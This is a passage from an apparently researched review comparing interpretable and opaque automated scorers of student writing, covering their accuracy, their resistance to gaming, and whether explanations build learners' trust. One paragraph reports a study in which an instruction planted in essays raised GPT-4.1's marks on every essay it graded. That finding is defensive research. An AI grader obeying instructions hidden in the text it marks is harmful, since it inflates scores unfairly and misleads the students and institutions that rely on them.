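Anyone can check the addition, the thresholds and the wording of the statements, and compare each label with the student's answer. But nobody can see why the LLM gave the remark about the drawer a 0. It may have followed the labelling instruction to give a 0 when an answer merely implies a statement, or it may have overlooked the remark. Keeping the explanation that the program discards wouldn't settle this, because that explanation could be unfaithful too.

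How the model makes each judgment is still hidden, but this is easier to manage than the opacity of a neural scorer, because each judgment concerns one narrow question and a person can overrule it. However, someone must first notice the error. With 15 statements per answer, a test with 100,000 answers would involve 1.5 million labels, so developers could check only a sample and those that candidates disputed.

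A score can be unfair even when all the labels are correct. If a student explains that nerves in the skin respond to the loss of heat, and no statement covers this idea, the student gets no credit for it. This is especially likely to happen with unusual correct answers, because the statements come from what many students say. Statements that often occur together also cause the same problem as overlapping features in essay scoring, because quite different weights may produce almost the same scores.

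### Accuracy against opaque scorers

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on ten science and reading questions answered by American schoolchildren. The table shows average QWK with the human scores. Llama is an open LLM from Meta, and a fine-tuned model is one the researchers trained further on human-scored answers.

| Scorer | All questions | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
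| Second human rater | .88 | .93 | .79 | .91 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with the rubric | .78 | .82 | .76 | .68 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | .75 | .79 | .74 | .69 |
| AnalyticScore, labels by GPT-4.1-mini | .72 | .78 | .68 | .60 |
| AnalyticScore, labels by trained Llama | .71 | .77 | .68 | .60 |
| GPT-4.1, given the rubric and sample answers | .63 | .67 | .68 | .45 |
| NAM, an earlier interpretable scorer | .56 | .64 | .52 | .40 |

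AnalyticScore was on average .06 below the best opaque scorer, but the gap varied widely. On one science question, it matched the best opaque result at .86. On one question about an informational text, it reached only .59, against .77 for the best opaque scorers. With labels by GPT-4.1-mini, it met the usual standard of .70 on five of the ten questions, while the fine-tuned Llama with the rubric met it on eight. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding up weights may miss some of the logic needed to score complex questions. For example, a rubric might give credit for a character trait only if the student also supports it with evidence from the story, and a plain sum can't express that condition.

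AnalyticScore clearly beat GPT-4.1, which scored the answers directly. But AnalyticScore learned its weights from between 1,000 and 1,500 scored answers per question, while GPT-4.1 was given only ten examples for each possible score, so the result doesn't show that dividing the task into steps made the scoring more accurate.

Labelling every answer with a commercial LLM is expensive, so the researchers trained a small version of Llama to do it. They used 10,000 pairs of answers and statements labelled by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The training raised AnalyticScore's average with Llama's labels from .58 to .71, so a testing organisation could run the labelling on its own computers with little loss of accuracy.

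### Do people agree with the labels?

The labels are the opaque part, so the researchers checked whether people would choose the same ones. Seven people with PhD-level training, including two of the researchers, labeled 50 answer-statement pairs from each subject area. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about .72 for science, .70 for informational texts and .68 for literature. The researchers then compared each LLM's labels with the majority's. The table shows the approximate QWK.

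| Model that chose the labels | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | .89 | .72 | .53 |
| o4-mini | .94 | .82 | .50 |
| Trained Llama | .90 | .72 | .81 |

The figures for science are reassuring, but those for literature are hard to interpret. Llama was trained on o4-mini's labels but agreed with people far better than o4-mini did. With only 50 pairs, a few unusual cases could have produced this result. The published confidence intervals, only .01 or .02 wide, are implausibly narrow for such a small sample.

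Agreement was also much weaker on partial paraphrases. The trained Llama's F1 in each area was only about .2 for partial paraphrases (label 1), but above .9 for absent statements (label 0). Because most statements are absent from most answers, overall agreement can be high even when the model judges borderline cases poorly. A student who disputes a score is likely to be disputing a borderline case. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to the label being ambiguous and rare, and recommend a clearer task.

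### Named features for whole essays

A short answer can earn credit for stating particular ideas, but essay raters also look for qualities that no list of statements can capture, such as a clear introduction. In *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features*, Bruno and Becker (2025) propose a more general approach in which developers write prompts instead of programming features. A developer might ask an LLM, "Does each paragraph make one main point?" and use its answer as an input to a simple scoring model.

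This could avoid misleading features such as the "cohesion strength" that partly counted sentences. But the measurement is less definite, because an LLM's answer about paragraphs may vary with the wording of the question, whereas anyone can recount the errors in an essay and get the same number.

In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025), Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues at the education company Pearson tested how well an LLM can make such judgments. They divided two broad traits of writing into four subtraits each. The subtraits of organisation, for instance, included the introduction and the conclusion. Two people scored each of 225 responses that middle-school students wrote for 45 writing tasks. GPT-4o mini scored the same subtraits from instructions alone, ten times per response.

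| Subtrait | QWK between people | QWK between GPT-4o mini and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | .67 | .29 |
| Conclusion | .68 | .33 |
| Paragraph organisation | .52 | .37 |
| Cohesion and transitions | .49 | .33 |
| Facts and quotations | .58 | .49 |
| Explanation of main points | .56 | .28 |
| Formal style | .46 | .33 |
| Specialised vocabulary | .38 | .34 |

The LLM fell furthest short of people on introductions and conclusions, which people found easiest to score consistently. It also rarely gave extreme scores. For the explanation of main points, it gave the lowest score to only 1 percent of the responses that deserved it. Its ten scores for the same response were very similar, so averaging more runs would not fix these errors.

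People found it harder to agree here than in normal scoring, because responses to different tasks were mixed and the software did not show the task with each response. Even so, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM's scores are too inaccurate for a high-stakes test, and suggest using them to inform feedback in lower-stakes settings.

The LLM also had to quote the passages that supported each score, and it often quoted too much. For transitions, one rater highlighted individual linking words, while the LLM selected the whole sentences that contained them. When a response had no conclusion, the rater highlighted nothing and the LLM selected the entire text. A student shown the entire text as evidence would not learn that the conclusion was missing.

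The average of the human subtrait scores correlated with the human trait score at .72 for organisation and .77 for evidence. Subtraits therefore accounted for just over half of the variation in trait scores, and some of that may be because the same raters gave both. The researchers have not yet trained a model that computes a trait score from the subtraits. Until they do, telling a student that a weak conclusion lowered the organisation score would be a guess, because the subtrait scores are assessed separately and are not used to produce the trait score.

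Duolingo builds this connection into the scoring of its English test, according to Huang and colleagues. The company divides writing ability into components and lets each measurement by an LLM affect the score only through its own component. If an LLM misjudges an essay's vocabulary, the error can't also lower the score for content. The company can calculate how much the vocabulary component contributed to the score, although the LLM's judgment of the vocabulary is still opaque.

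## What does interpretability cost in accuracy and in openness to gaming?

Opaque scorers are often less accurate and easier to fool than testing organisations assume when they choose them over readable ones. Their reasons for that choice are often practical and have some basis. They expect a readable scorer to agree less well with human raters, and they worry that candidates who know what it counts will produce more of that without writing any better.

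### Accuracy on the same essays

In essay scoring, neural networks have often had only a small advantage over readable models, although they can pick up qualities of writing that nobody has managed to define as features. *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?* (Mayfield and Black, 2020) compared BERT with a simple model that recorded which words, short phrases and similar patterns each essay contained. The comparison used five collections of about 1,800 school essays each. The simple model was ahead by .05 QWK on one collection and behind by .04 on another. Across all five, both averaged .758, even counting only the best version of BERT for each collection. BERT took 30 to 100 times as long to train. Mayfield and Black expected more careful tuning to improve BERT only slightly.

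In a more recent comparison, a feature-based scorer outperformed individual neural networks. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used 17,307 argumentative essays in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, keeping a tenth for testing. Their feature-based scorer, which measured things like length, spelling errors and word frequencies, reached a QWK of .822. The best single neural network, a version of DeBERTa, reached .790. The networks read only about the first 512 words or word fragments of each essay, but this may not explain the gap, because networks designed for longer texts did no better. Tuning probably matters more. In a public competition on essays from the same source, the leading entries scored between .827 and .833, and the second-placed one combined five DeBERTa models with hand-made features.

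The table sets these results beside those for AnalyticScore, the short-answer scorer that adds up weights for labelled statements.

| Comparison | Simpler model, QWK | Neural model, QWK | Can a person follow the simpler model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield and Black, school essays | .76 | .76 | No, it has thousands of patterns |
| Wang and colleagues, longer essays | .82 | .79 | No, three models vote, one of them neural |
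| Kim and colleagues, short answers | .72 | .78 | Yes, apart from how an LLM chose the labels |

Only the last row compares a readable scorer with an opaque one. The other two show that counts and simple measurements contain most of the information needed to predict raters' scores. That is encouraging for readable models, but a formula short enough to read has to leave out most of those counts, which may make it less accurate. The ETS experiment on recorded speech suggests that the loss can be small, because a much shorter formula predicted human scores almost as well.

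When QWK falls from .78 to .72, weighted disagreement with human raters, relative to chance, rises from .22 to .28, or by about a quarter. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable for classroom practice, but it is large if the score decides a visa.

### Language models that mark from instructions

The objection that interpretable scoring is less accurate is weakest when the alternative is an LLM that has only been told how to mark. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reviews several experiments, two of which used the same 480 TOEFL essays. Wang and Gayed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human-scored essays and reached a QWK of .78, well above the more capable GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Gayed reached .828 with an open model trained in the same way. Training on human scores mattered more than general ability, and a readable formula can be fitted to human scores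 too. A published formula also stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas the review describes a study in which an LLM's agreement with human raters declined between two dates, possibly because the company had updated the model.

LLMs that mark from instructions also tend to be lenient. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (August 2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, each mark 50 bioscience essays by first-year students at a British university in four ways. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. ChatGPT's average was higher in seven of the eight cases, by up to 7.3 points, although one of these seven differences was not statistically significant. In the eighth case it was 3.6 points lower. Both versions were most generous when they had only the rubric and marked all the essays in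 a single chat. Giving them examples of human marks reduced the excess to between about 2 and 5 points.

A more serious problem than leniency is that ChatGPT hardly separated strong essays from weak ones. According to Kay and colleagues' statistical model, an essay that a person had marked at 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. A university could correct for leniency by subtracting a few points from every mark, but that wouldn't make the ranking any better. ChatGPT was fairly consistent when it marked the same essay again, but that didn't mean its marks were accurate.

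Part of this pattern may come from the human marks. Only one person marked each essay, and the researchers deliberately chose essays with a wide range of marks, so some of the highest and lowest marks will have been flukes. A second human marker would also have given those essays marks closer to the average. But this could hardly explain a line that is almost flat. Kay and colleagues suggest that future comparisons use a consensus of several human markers.

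A larger study had similar results. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge had LLMs mark undergraduate essays from three universities. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that the models matched the human degree class only about half the time. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the number of essays as 761 and the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy ranged from 35 to 65 percent, even though the researchers varied the instructions and supplied full marking criteria. Matching the degree class is a strict standard, since marks of 69 and 70 fall in different classes. But these models, too, gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did and strong essays lower marks.

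ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* (2026) reports that they also gave higher marks to essays that were longer and had more complex vocabulary and sentences. Better essays often have these qualities, so the pattern alone does not prove that the marks were wrong. But it does show that replacing a feature-based scorer with an LLM may not solve the old problem of rewarding length.

### The NAEP mathematics challenge

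The 2023 competition that Kim and colleagues cite, in which no scorer of mathematics answers met the criteria for interpretability, also provides some evidence about accuracy. Its ten questions came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American students know. *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (Morris, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the two grand-prize winners, which used DeBERTa models trained on about 250,000 human-scored answers. An entry counted as accurate on a question if its QWK with the human scores was within .05 of the agreement between two human scorers. This entry met that standard on nine of the ten questions.

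"Near human" is slightly generous, because people agreed so closely on these answers. In Morris and colleagues' table, QWK averages .957 between two people and .934 between the model and a person. The difference is only .023, but it means about 50% more disagreement between the model and a person than between two people.

The competition's rules weaken the evidence that accuracy and readability conflict, even though every entry failed on interpretability. Interpretability was a separate challenge with a secondary award for teams that could explain their models in terms of the ability being measured, so a team that wanted a grand prize had little reason to give up accuracy for it. The Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) states that judges required every technical report to be transparent about the methods, but a team can describe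 its methods openly even if its model is opaque.

An earlier NAEP competition, on reading in 2021, required entrants to document their models' interpretability. *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a paper for NAGB, the board that oversees NAEP, reports that only three of the 15 submissions failed to meet the acceptance criteria. The most accurate entries were still based on networks like BERT, so judges could find an entry transparent and explainable enough even though nobody could follow how its model got from an answer to a score.

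One result from 2023 does suggest that interpretability reduces accuracy. All but one of the entries used a language model, and the exception was not accurate on any question. However, one entry is too few to tell whether the method or the team was at fault. Morris and colleagues' system included a simpler part that worked well. Before using DeBERTa, they ran a classifier based on word counts to pick out answers that clearly deserved the lowest score. For some questions, it removed more than half of the lowest-scoring answers from the training data. A readable model might similarly handle the easy answers and leave the hard ones to a neural network or a person.

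These comparisons suggest that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable scorer depends mainly on what earns credit. The loss is likely to be large when a scorer must work out what an answer means, as in mathematics or questions about a story. AnalyticScore, for instance, fell further behind the best opaque scorer in reading than in science. The loss is usually small for the general quality of an essay or recorded speech, because many measurable properties correlate with raters' scores. It can disappear when the comparison is with an LLM not trained on human scores.

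### Coaching and nonsense essays

The other objection is that people can game a scorer once they know how it works. If a test's developers publish the features it scores, coaching companies can teach candidates to produce them. Scores then rise without any improvement in ability, and candidates who can pay for coaching gain the most.

The best-known demonstration of gaming comes from Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2014 he and students from MIT and Harvard built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, which took up to three keywords and produced an essay of grammatical, elaborate sentences that meant nothing. Commercial scoring programs, including e-rater, gave such essays high scores.

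BABEL proved that these programs could give high scores to meaningless text, which is a serious failure of validity. It is weaker evidence that candidates could cheat this way in a real examination, because they can't run a generator in a supervised room and a human rater would spot the nonsense at once. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-Generated Essays* (2018), the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor showed that software could also tell BABEL's essays from genuine ones very accurately. However, a detector trained on one generator may miss other kinds of empty writing, including paragraphs that candidates memorise and reproduce in the examination.

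More than a decade before BABEL, ETS invited writing experts to try to fool its scorer, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues gave the experts detailed information about how e-rater worked and asked them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low, and one succeeded by repeating the same text many times. The researchers warned against using e-rater as the only rater in a high-stakes test. An organisation deciding whether to publish its scorer's features would need to know how much that information helps people game the scorer, but the study can't show this because all the experts had the information.

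### Opaque scorers can be fooled too

Keeping a scorer opaque is not a good defence against gaming, because people can exploit it without understanding how it works. Anyone who can get practice essays scored can change one thing at a time and see how it affects the score. An opaque model may also have weaknesses that even its developers don't know about.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues found in *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) that neural scorers, including ones built on BERT, often gave nearly the same score after an essay had been badly damaged, but could change it a lot after a trivial edit. A few words largely determined the score, whatever the context. Although the networks could represent word order and grammar, they scored essays much like a model that uses only a list of the words in them. This may help explain why Mayfield and Black's word-based model did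 as well as BERT. Singla and colleagues proposed detectors that flag essays likely to cause either kind of error.

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports Ravindran and Choi's finding that duplicating the text of a response raised a neural scorer's average score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The same trick had fooled e-rater's features, so it also worked on a model that wasn't explicitly designed to count anything.

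High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't protect a scorer from being gamed. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a grader with an F1 of .98 on real answers. It accepted 6, 19 and 44 percent of three kinds of artificial answers written to deceive it, before the researchers retrained it on such answers. Accuracy studies use answers from people who were mostly trying to answer the question, so they don't measure how a scorer treats attempts to trick it.

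LLMs may also follow instructions hidden in the text they are marking. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this by planting an instruction in 100 school essays before GPT-4.1 marked them. Every essay gained at least 2 points on a 27-point scale, and the average gain was 6.43 points. This was a small trial with one model, and developers are working on defences. But a formula that counts errors or connectives can't follow instructions in the text, so the readable scorer is safer against this kind of gaming.

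### A readable scorer that resisted padding

Walsh and Ivan tested a partly readable scorer. Their company, Acuity Insights, uses it for a test in which students write how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. LLMs check each answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression that people can read converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers and scored them again.

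| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Name the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Restate the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Padding did not raise scores on average, and repetition lowered them. Spelling errors had little effect until the researchers changed about a third of the characters, which is desirable because the test isn't meant to measure spelling. Answers to the wrong question lost many points.

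The stock sentence raised the average score by 0.17 points. Walsh and Ivan call the effect very small, but weak candidates may have gained more. The sample included many answers near the top of the scale, which had little or no room to rise, and the scores became less spread out after the change. Both facts are consistent with larger gains for low-scoring answers. Adding a stock sentence is also the most realistic of the four tricks, since people already memorise such phrases for tests of this kind.

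These results come from the product's own vendor, the test is intended mainly for low-stakes use, and the researchers did not try to exploit detailed knowledge of the features. Even so, the results show that a readable formula does not have to be easy to game. Its resistance depends on what the features measure. Padding raises the score if a feature counts words, but not if it judges whether the writer proposes a solution.

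A readable formula also helps developers limit gaming, because they can calculate how many points a given amount of padding adds and then cap the credit for length. With an opaque scorer, they have to discover the problem by experiment. Coaches can do the same calculation if the organisation publishes the weights, so it might publish the features and share the exact weights only with auditors. It could also have people score some or all of the responses, as ETS and the Texas Education Agency do.

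### When is practising a feature the same as learning?

Supporters of published features argue, reasonably, that coaching is less of a worry when a feature belongs to the construct, because candidates who practise it are learning what the test is meant to measure. For example, someone who practises checking what a partner meant, or developing the partner's topic, becomes better at conversation. Publishing such features would help everyone, including candidates who can't afford a coach.

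The reply fails most clearly for proxies such as word length, which a learner can increase without writing any better. It also fails when a feature is measured more crudely than its name suggests, like the "cohesion strength" feature that partly counted sentences.

A scoring formula can also fail when it rewards a genuine part of the construct, if more is not always better. Suppose a dialog scorer adds 0.05 points for every backchannel, such as "uh-huh". A quiet learner who goes from two to six in a conversation gains 0.2 points and probably seems a better listener, but one who goes from two to forty gains 1.9 points and becomes very irritating to talk to. Even a sensible limit on how many backchannels earn points doesn't help if the learner says "uh-huh" without listening, because the formula counts the word, not the attention it is supposed to show.

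Finally, candidates may practise what the formula covers and neglect what it leaves out. A course based on the ETS speech model, for example, would sensibly teach fluency and ignore topic development, which the model didn't measure. Candidates might really become more fluent, but their scores would no longer mean the same thing, because the developers had fitted the weights to speakers who had not been coached in this way. Among those speakers, fluent people were usually good at developing a topic too, which might stop being true after enough coaching.

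Researchers can test whether learners could game a particular feature once it is published. They could teach the feature to only one of two groups of learners, then have both the program and human raters score new essays or conversations from both groups, without telling the raters who had been taught. If teaching the feature raises both sets of scores by similar amounts, the learners' work has improved. If it raises the program's scores much more, developers need to change the feature or give it less weight before they publish it.

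## Does explaining a score make learners trust it?

Explaining an automated score sometimes makes learners trust it more, but in several experiments the effect was small, mixed or absent. Their trust can depend more on how the grade compares with what they expected than on whether it was explained.

The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave groups different amounts of explanation, then asked how much they trusted the grading or how fair it seemed. Because the experiments varied the explanation and not the scoring model, they don't show whether people would trust an interpretable scorer more than an opaque one with an equally convincing explanation.

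### Adjusted grades in an online course

The best-known experiment, Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), tested whether a pattern seen in a university class would appear under controlled conditions. Some students in the class noticed that their teaching assistant marked homework more harshly than others did. The instructor's promise to correct the grades statistically reassured them, but they became upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades.

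In the study, 103 learners on a large online course each wrote an essay, graded it and had it graded by other learners. An algorithm then adjusted the peers' grades, because some graders are harsher or less accurate than others. The learners had to decide whether to trust this computed grade, and their course certificates depended on it. The scoring was only partly automated, since the original grades came from people.

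Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three messages:

- **No explanation (39 learners).** One sentence gave the grade and described it as the one the learner had received from peers.
- **Procedure (34 learners).** The message explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted the peers' grades for bias and accuracy.
- **Procedure and grades (30 learners).** The message added each peer's original grade and showed how the procedure had arrived at the final one.

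On the same page, the learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and classed learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

| Message | Mean trust, disappointed learners | Mean trust, other learners |
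|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all learners, the type of message made no significant difference to trust. But learners who got a lower grade than they had estimated trusted the grading much less than the others did if they received no explanation or the fullest one. If they read only about the procedure, they trusted it about as much as the others did. Trust also fell as the grade dropped further below the learner's estimate, both with no explanation (a correlation of −.59) and with the fullest one (−.55). There was almost no such relationship among learners who read only about the procedure.

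Kizilcec explains this with two ideas from psychology. The first, expectation violation, is that people who get a worse grade than they expected look for something that justifies it, while people who get the grade they expected have little reason to study an explanation. The second, procedural justice, is that people can accept a bad outcome if they believe the procedure was fair. Explaining the grading procedure gave disappointed learners a reason to believe it was fair. Also showing them the individual grades may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the result. Learners did report understanding the grading better when they saw only the procedure.

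Seeing the individual grades may also have given learners a good reason to trust the adjusted grade less. If four peers gave an essay 5, 6, 9 and 10, an adjusted grade of 7 looks much less certain than it would on its own.

The groups were small, so the details are uncertain. The published statistics imply that roughly 19 learners with no explanation and 15 with the fullest one were disappointed. If half of the middle group were disappointed, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 has a margin of error of about 0.8, so it could be due to chance. The difference between 3.72 and 2.77 is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

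The gap also closed partly because trust among learners who were not disappointed was 0.48 points lower with the account of the procedure than with no explanation. The evidence for this drop is almost as good as the evidence for the rise among disappointed learners, though Kizilcec treats the attitudes of those who were not disappointed as unaffected. The longer messages may have lowered some learners' trust by revealing that an algorithm had changed their grades, which the shortest message did not mention.

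### Explaining how an essay scorer works

In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested two explanations of an automated essay scorer, which they designed after studying what students wanted to know. One described in writing how the system worked in general, and the other stated its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation.

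The grade itself had a large influence, especially how far it differed from the student's own estimate. Kizilcec's experiment also found that disappointment had an effect while the messages had none overall. An average across all students could still hide a benefit for those with disappointing grades.

### An AI grader with a published accuracy rate

Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, gave students much more information and made sure they read it. The students were taking an introductory computing course for non-specialists at a large American university and received a little extra credit. They described in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 graded the descriptions and gave written feedback.

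The researchers randomly assigned 81 students to an explanation and 74 to a control group. The control group learned only that an AI system would grade the answers. The other group read that

- developers had built the grader using earlier students' answers, which experienced staff had validated;
- it was about as accurate as human graders;
- it judged the overall meaning of an answer instead of looking for keywords;
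- it was occasionally wrong, so students could reword an answer it had marked incorrect.

These students then took a short quiz on the statement, with several attempts at each question. Each question in the exercise also showed how many real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how accurate it had been.

Afterwards, both groups rated nine statements on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The table shows the seven most relevant. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

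| Statement | Explanation | Control | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | .03 |
| The feedback helped me improve my answers | 0.85 | 0.66 | .08 |
| I am satisfied with the grader overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | .61 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 | .77 |
| I want it for feedback when preparing for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 | .37 |
| I want it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | .80 |
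| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | .98 |

Only perceived accuracy differed significantly (p = 0.027). Students who had read the explanation were no more willing to let the system grade their exams. The published averages and spreads are consistent with an effect on this willingness of between about −0.4 and +0.3 points, so the explanation may have had a small effect, but a large gain is unlikely.

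Even the result for accuracy is fairly weak evidence of greater trust. The students had just read that the grader was accurate, answered quiz questions about this and seen an accuracy rate beside every question, so some may have repeated what they had learned. The result could also be due to chance. With nine comparisons, at least one difference this clear would turn up about one time in five if the explanation had no effect and the answers were independent. However, the explanation addressed beliefs about accuracy most directly, so a real effect would be most likely there.

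The explanation did seem to make students more willing to comment. Those who had read the explanation wrote an average of 34 characters when asked for any other comments on the grader, compared with 13 in the control group. Orgill and colleagues regard this finding as preliminary.

### Visual design and Shapley values

An explanation can fail because learners do not understand it. Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, tested whether ordinary interface design could help. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to technical methods for explaining a model's output. In their experiment with 245 students at a German university, visual elements made the presentation of essay scores easier to understand, even when it contained little information.

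Adding more information about the AI system did not always help. Hartmann and Hobert warn that combining this information with the visual elements could at worst overload students, which fits Kizilcec's idea that the fullest explanation confused people. Hartmann and Hobert also conclude that a system is more trustworthy when it is easier to understand, but a clear picture can make a score look reliable without making it more accurate.

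A technical explanation did better in *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, where telling people about SHAP increased their trust in an LLM's essay scores. This experiment comes closest to testing the post-hoc explanations a testing organisation might attach to an opaque scorer. People with a middling level of computational thinking (roughly, the ability to analyse problems as a programmer does) trusted the scores most, but the effect of the disclosure did not depend on their level.

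### Scores that learners only imagined

Two experiments in China asked students how they would react to a grade in a short written scenario. Chai, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, described three situations to university students: a speaking test that decided which English class they would join, a grade for work during a course, and a final paper. In the AI version of the speaking test, the student talked with a computer, which then scored pronunciation, expression and fluency. In the other version, a teacher talked with the student and scored the test.

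In the first of three studies, 172 students read both versions of every situation and rated how fair each evaluator was, from 1 to 7. They rated AI fairer than teachers in all three situations. In the third study, with 145 different students, half read that the evaluator would explain the grade in a note, and half read that it would not. The table combines the two studies.

| Situation and evaluator | Scenario denies an explanation | Scenario mentions none | Scenario promises an explanation |
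|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking test, AI | 4.40 | 5.60 | 6.03 |
| Speaking test, teacher | 3.63 | 5.30 | 5.70 |
| Course work, AI | 4.43 | 5.40 | 5.96 |
| Course work, teacher | 3.79 | 4.78 | 5.75 |
| Final paper, AI | 4.50 | 5.48 | 5.90 |
| Final paper, teacher | 3.97 | 5.20 | 5.87 |

Students rated AI as 1.4 to 1.6 points fairer when they were promised an explanation than when they were told they would get none. This effect is far larger than any in the experiments with real grades. But the middle column suggests that most of the difference came from telling students they would get no explanation. For the AI speaking test, the denial lowered the rating by 1.2 points, while the promise raised it by only 0.43. This comparison is rough because the middle column comes from different students, but the same pattern appears for AI in all three situations.

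The students never saw an explanation either. They rated the idea of a grade with reasons, which most people would prefer to a grade without them. A real explanation might be vague, confusing or obviously wrong. The ratings therefore show that students value the promise of an explanation, but not that they would be satisfied with the explanations scorers produce.

Chai and colleagues conclude that an explanation removes the difference in perceived fairness between AI and teachers. However, they report the difference on the speaking test as non-significant when their published test statistic (2.42) would normally indicate a significant one. AI may therefore have kept a small advantage on that test.

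In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 seventh-graders to imagine getting 6 out of 10 for mathematics homework, from either their teacher or an AI system. Some also read an explanation that they had lost four points for skipping steps in their working. The students rated the fairness of the grade from 1 to 5.

| Evaluator | Fairness without explanation | Fairness with explanation |
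|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.86 | 3.11 |
| Teacher | 3.17 | 3.99 |

The explanation raised trust in the teacher much more than in the AI system, although both gave the same reasons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation from a teacher reminds students of a personal relationship, whereas one from AI sounds mechanical. They call the gain for AI significant, but their regression does not support this, since its confidence interval for the effect (−0.08 to 0.56) includes zero.

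A more basic problem is that the researchers assigned whole classes to the four conditions, with only one class in each. If the class that read the teacher's explanation happened to like its mathematics teacher more than the others did, its fairness ratings would be higher for that reason alone, and nobody could separate this from the effect of the explanation. The researchers say that the classes were similar at the start, but their analysis treats the 250 students as if each had been assigned separately, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

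The students also rated how willing they were to accept the grade, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across AI and teacher grading, the average was 4.42 with an explanation and 3.52 without one. The increase was similar for both, so explanations could help people accept an automated grade even if they do little to make it seem fair.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the studies used "explanation" to mean very different things. Kizilcec described the procedure to learners as a way to correct for harsh graders, and Orgill and colleagues told students that their grader was about as accurate as a person. Both messages were favourable to the system, which Kizilcec suggests may be necessary for a positive response. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues explained to students what they had done wrong, and Kizilcec's list of individual grades could expose disagreement between graders.

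The accuracy statement that Conijn and colleagues tested had no effect, so a favourable message doesn't always work. Perceived accuracy did rise in Orgill and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they repeated their message throughout the exercise and quizzed students on it. Few testing organisations could make candidates pass a quiz about the scorer before seeing their results.

Whether an explanation appears to build or damage trust also depends on the share of learners who are disappointed. In Kizilcec's experiment, about half of the learners with no explanation were. If the averages in the table are right, giving learners the account of the procedure instead of no explanation would raise average trust from 3.25 to 3.72 in a group where 80 percent were disappointed, as could happen on a strictly marked course. It would lower average trust from 3.95 to 3.70 in a group where only 20 percent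 were disappointed, as could happen on a leniently marked one.

Stakes may work in a similar way. Orgill and colleagues' students could earn only a little extra credit, so they had less reason to resent a low mark. Their course already used another automated grader, and they could appeal to staff if it made a mistake. Orgill and colleagues suggest that this familiarity may explain why both groups were fairly willing to accept automated grading in exams. They also note that students in an earlier study trusted an automated grader less when it marked mathematical proofs, which are more complex than short descriptions of code. None of these experiments involved a test that decides a visa or university place.

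The experiments also measured different attitudes. Learners may understand a grade, consider it fair, believe it accurate or be willing to accept it. These attitudes are related, but one can change without the others. Kizilcec cites an earlier experiment in which explaining a recommendation made people more likely to accept it but did not increase their trust in the system. In Orgill and colleagues' experiment, students considered the grader more accurate but were no more willing to let it grade their exams.

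Kizilcec's trust score combined several of these attitudes. One of its four questions was about understanding and another was about trust in peers, so the score could rise even if learners' trust in the algorithm stayed the same. A teacher who wants to know whether students will accept a computed grade could learn more from what they do, such as whether they appeal it or ask for a person to re-mark the work.

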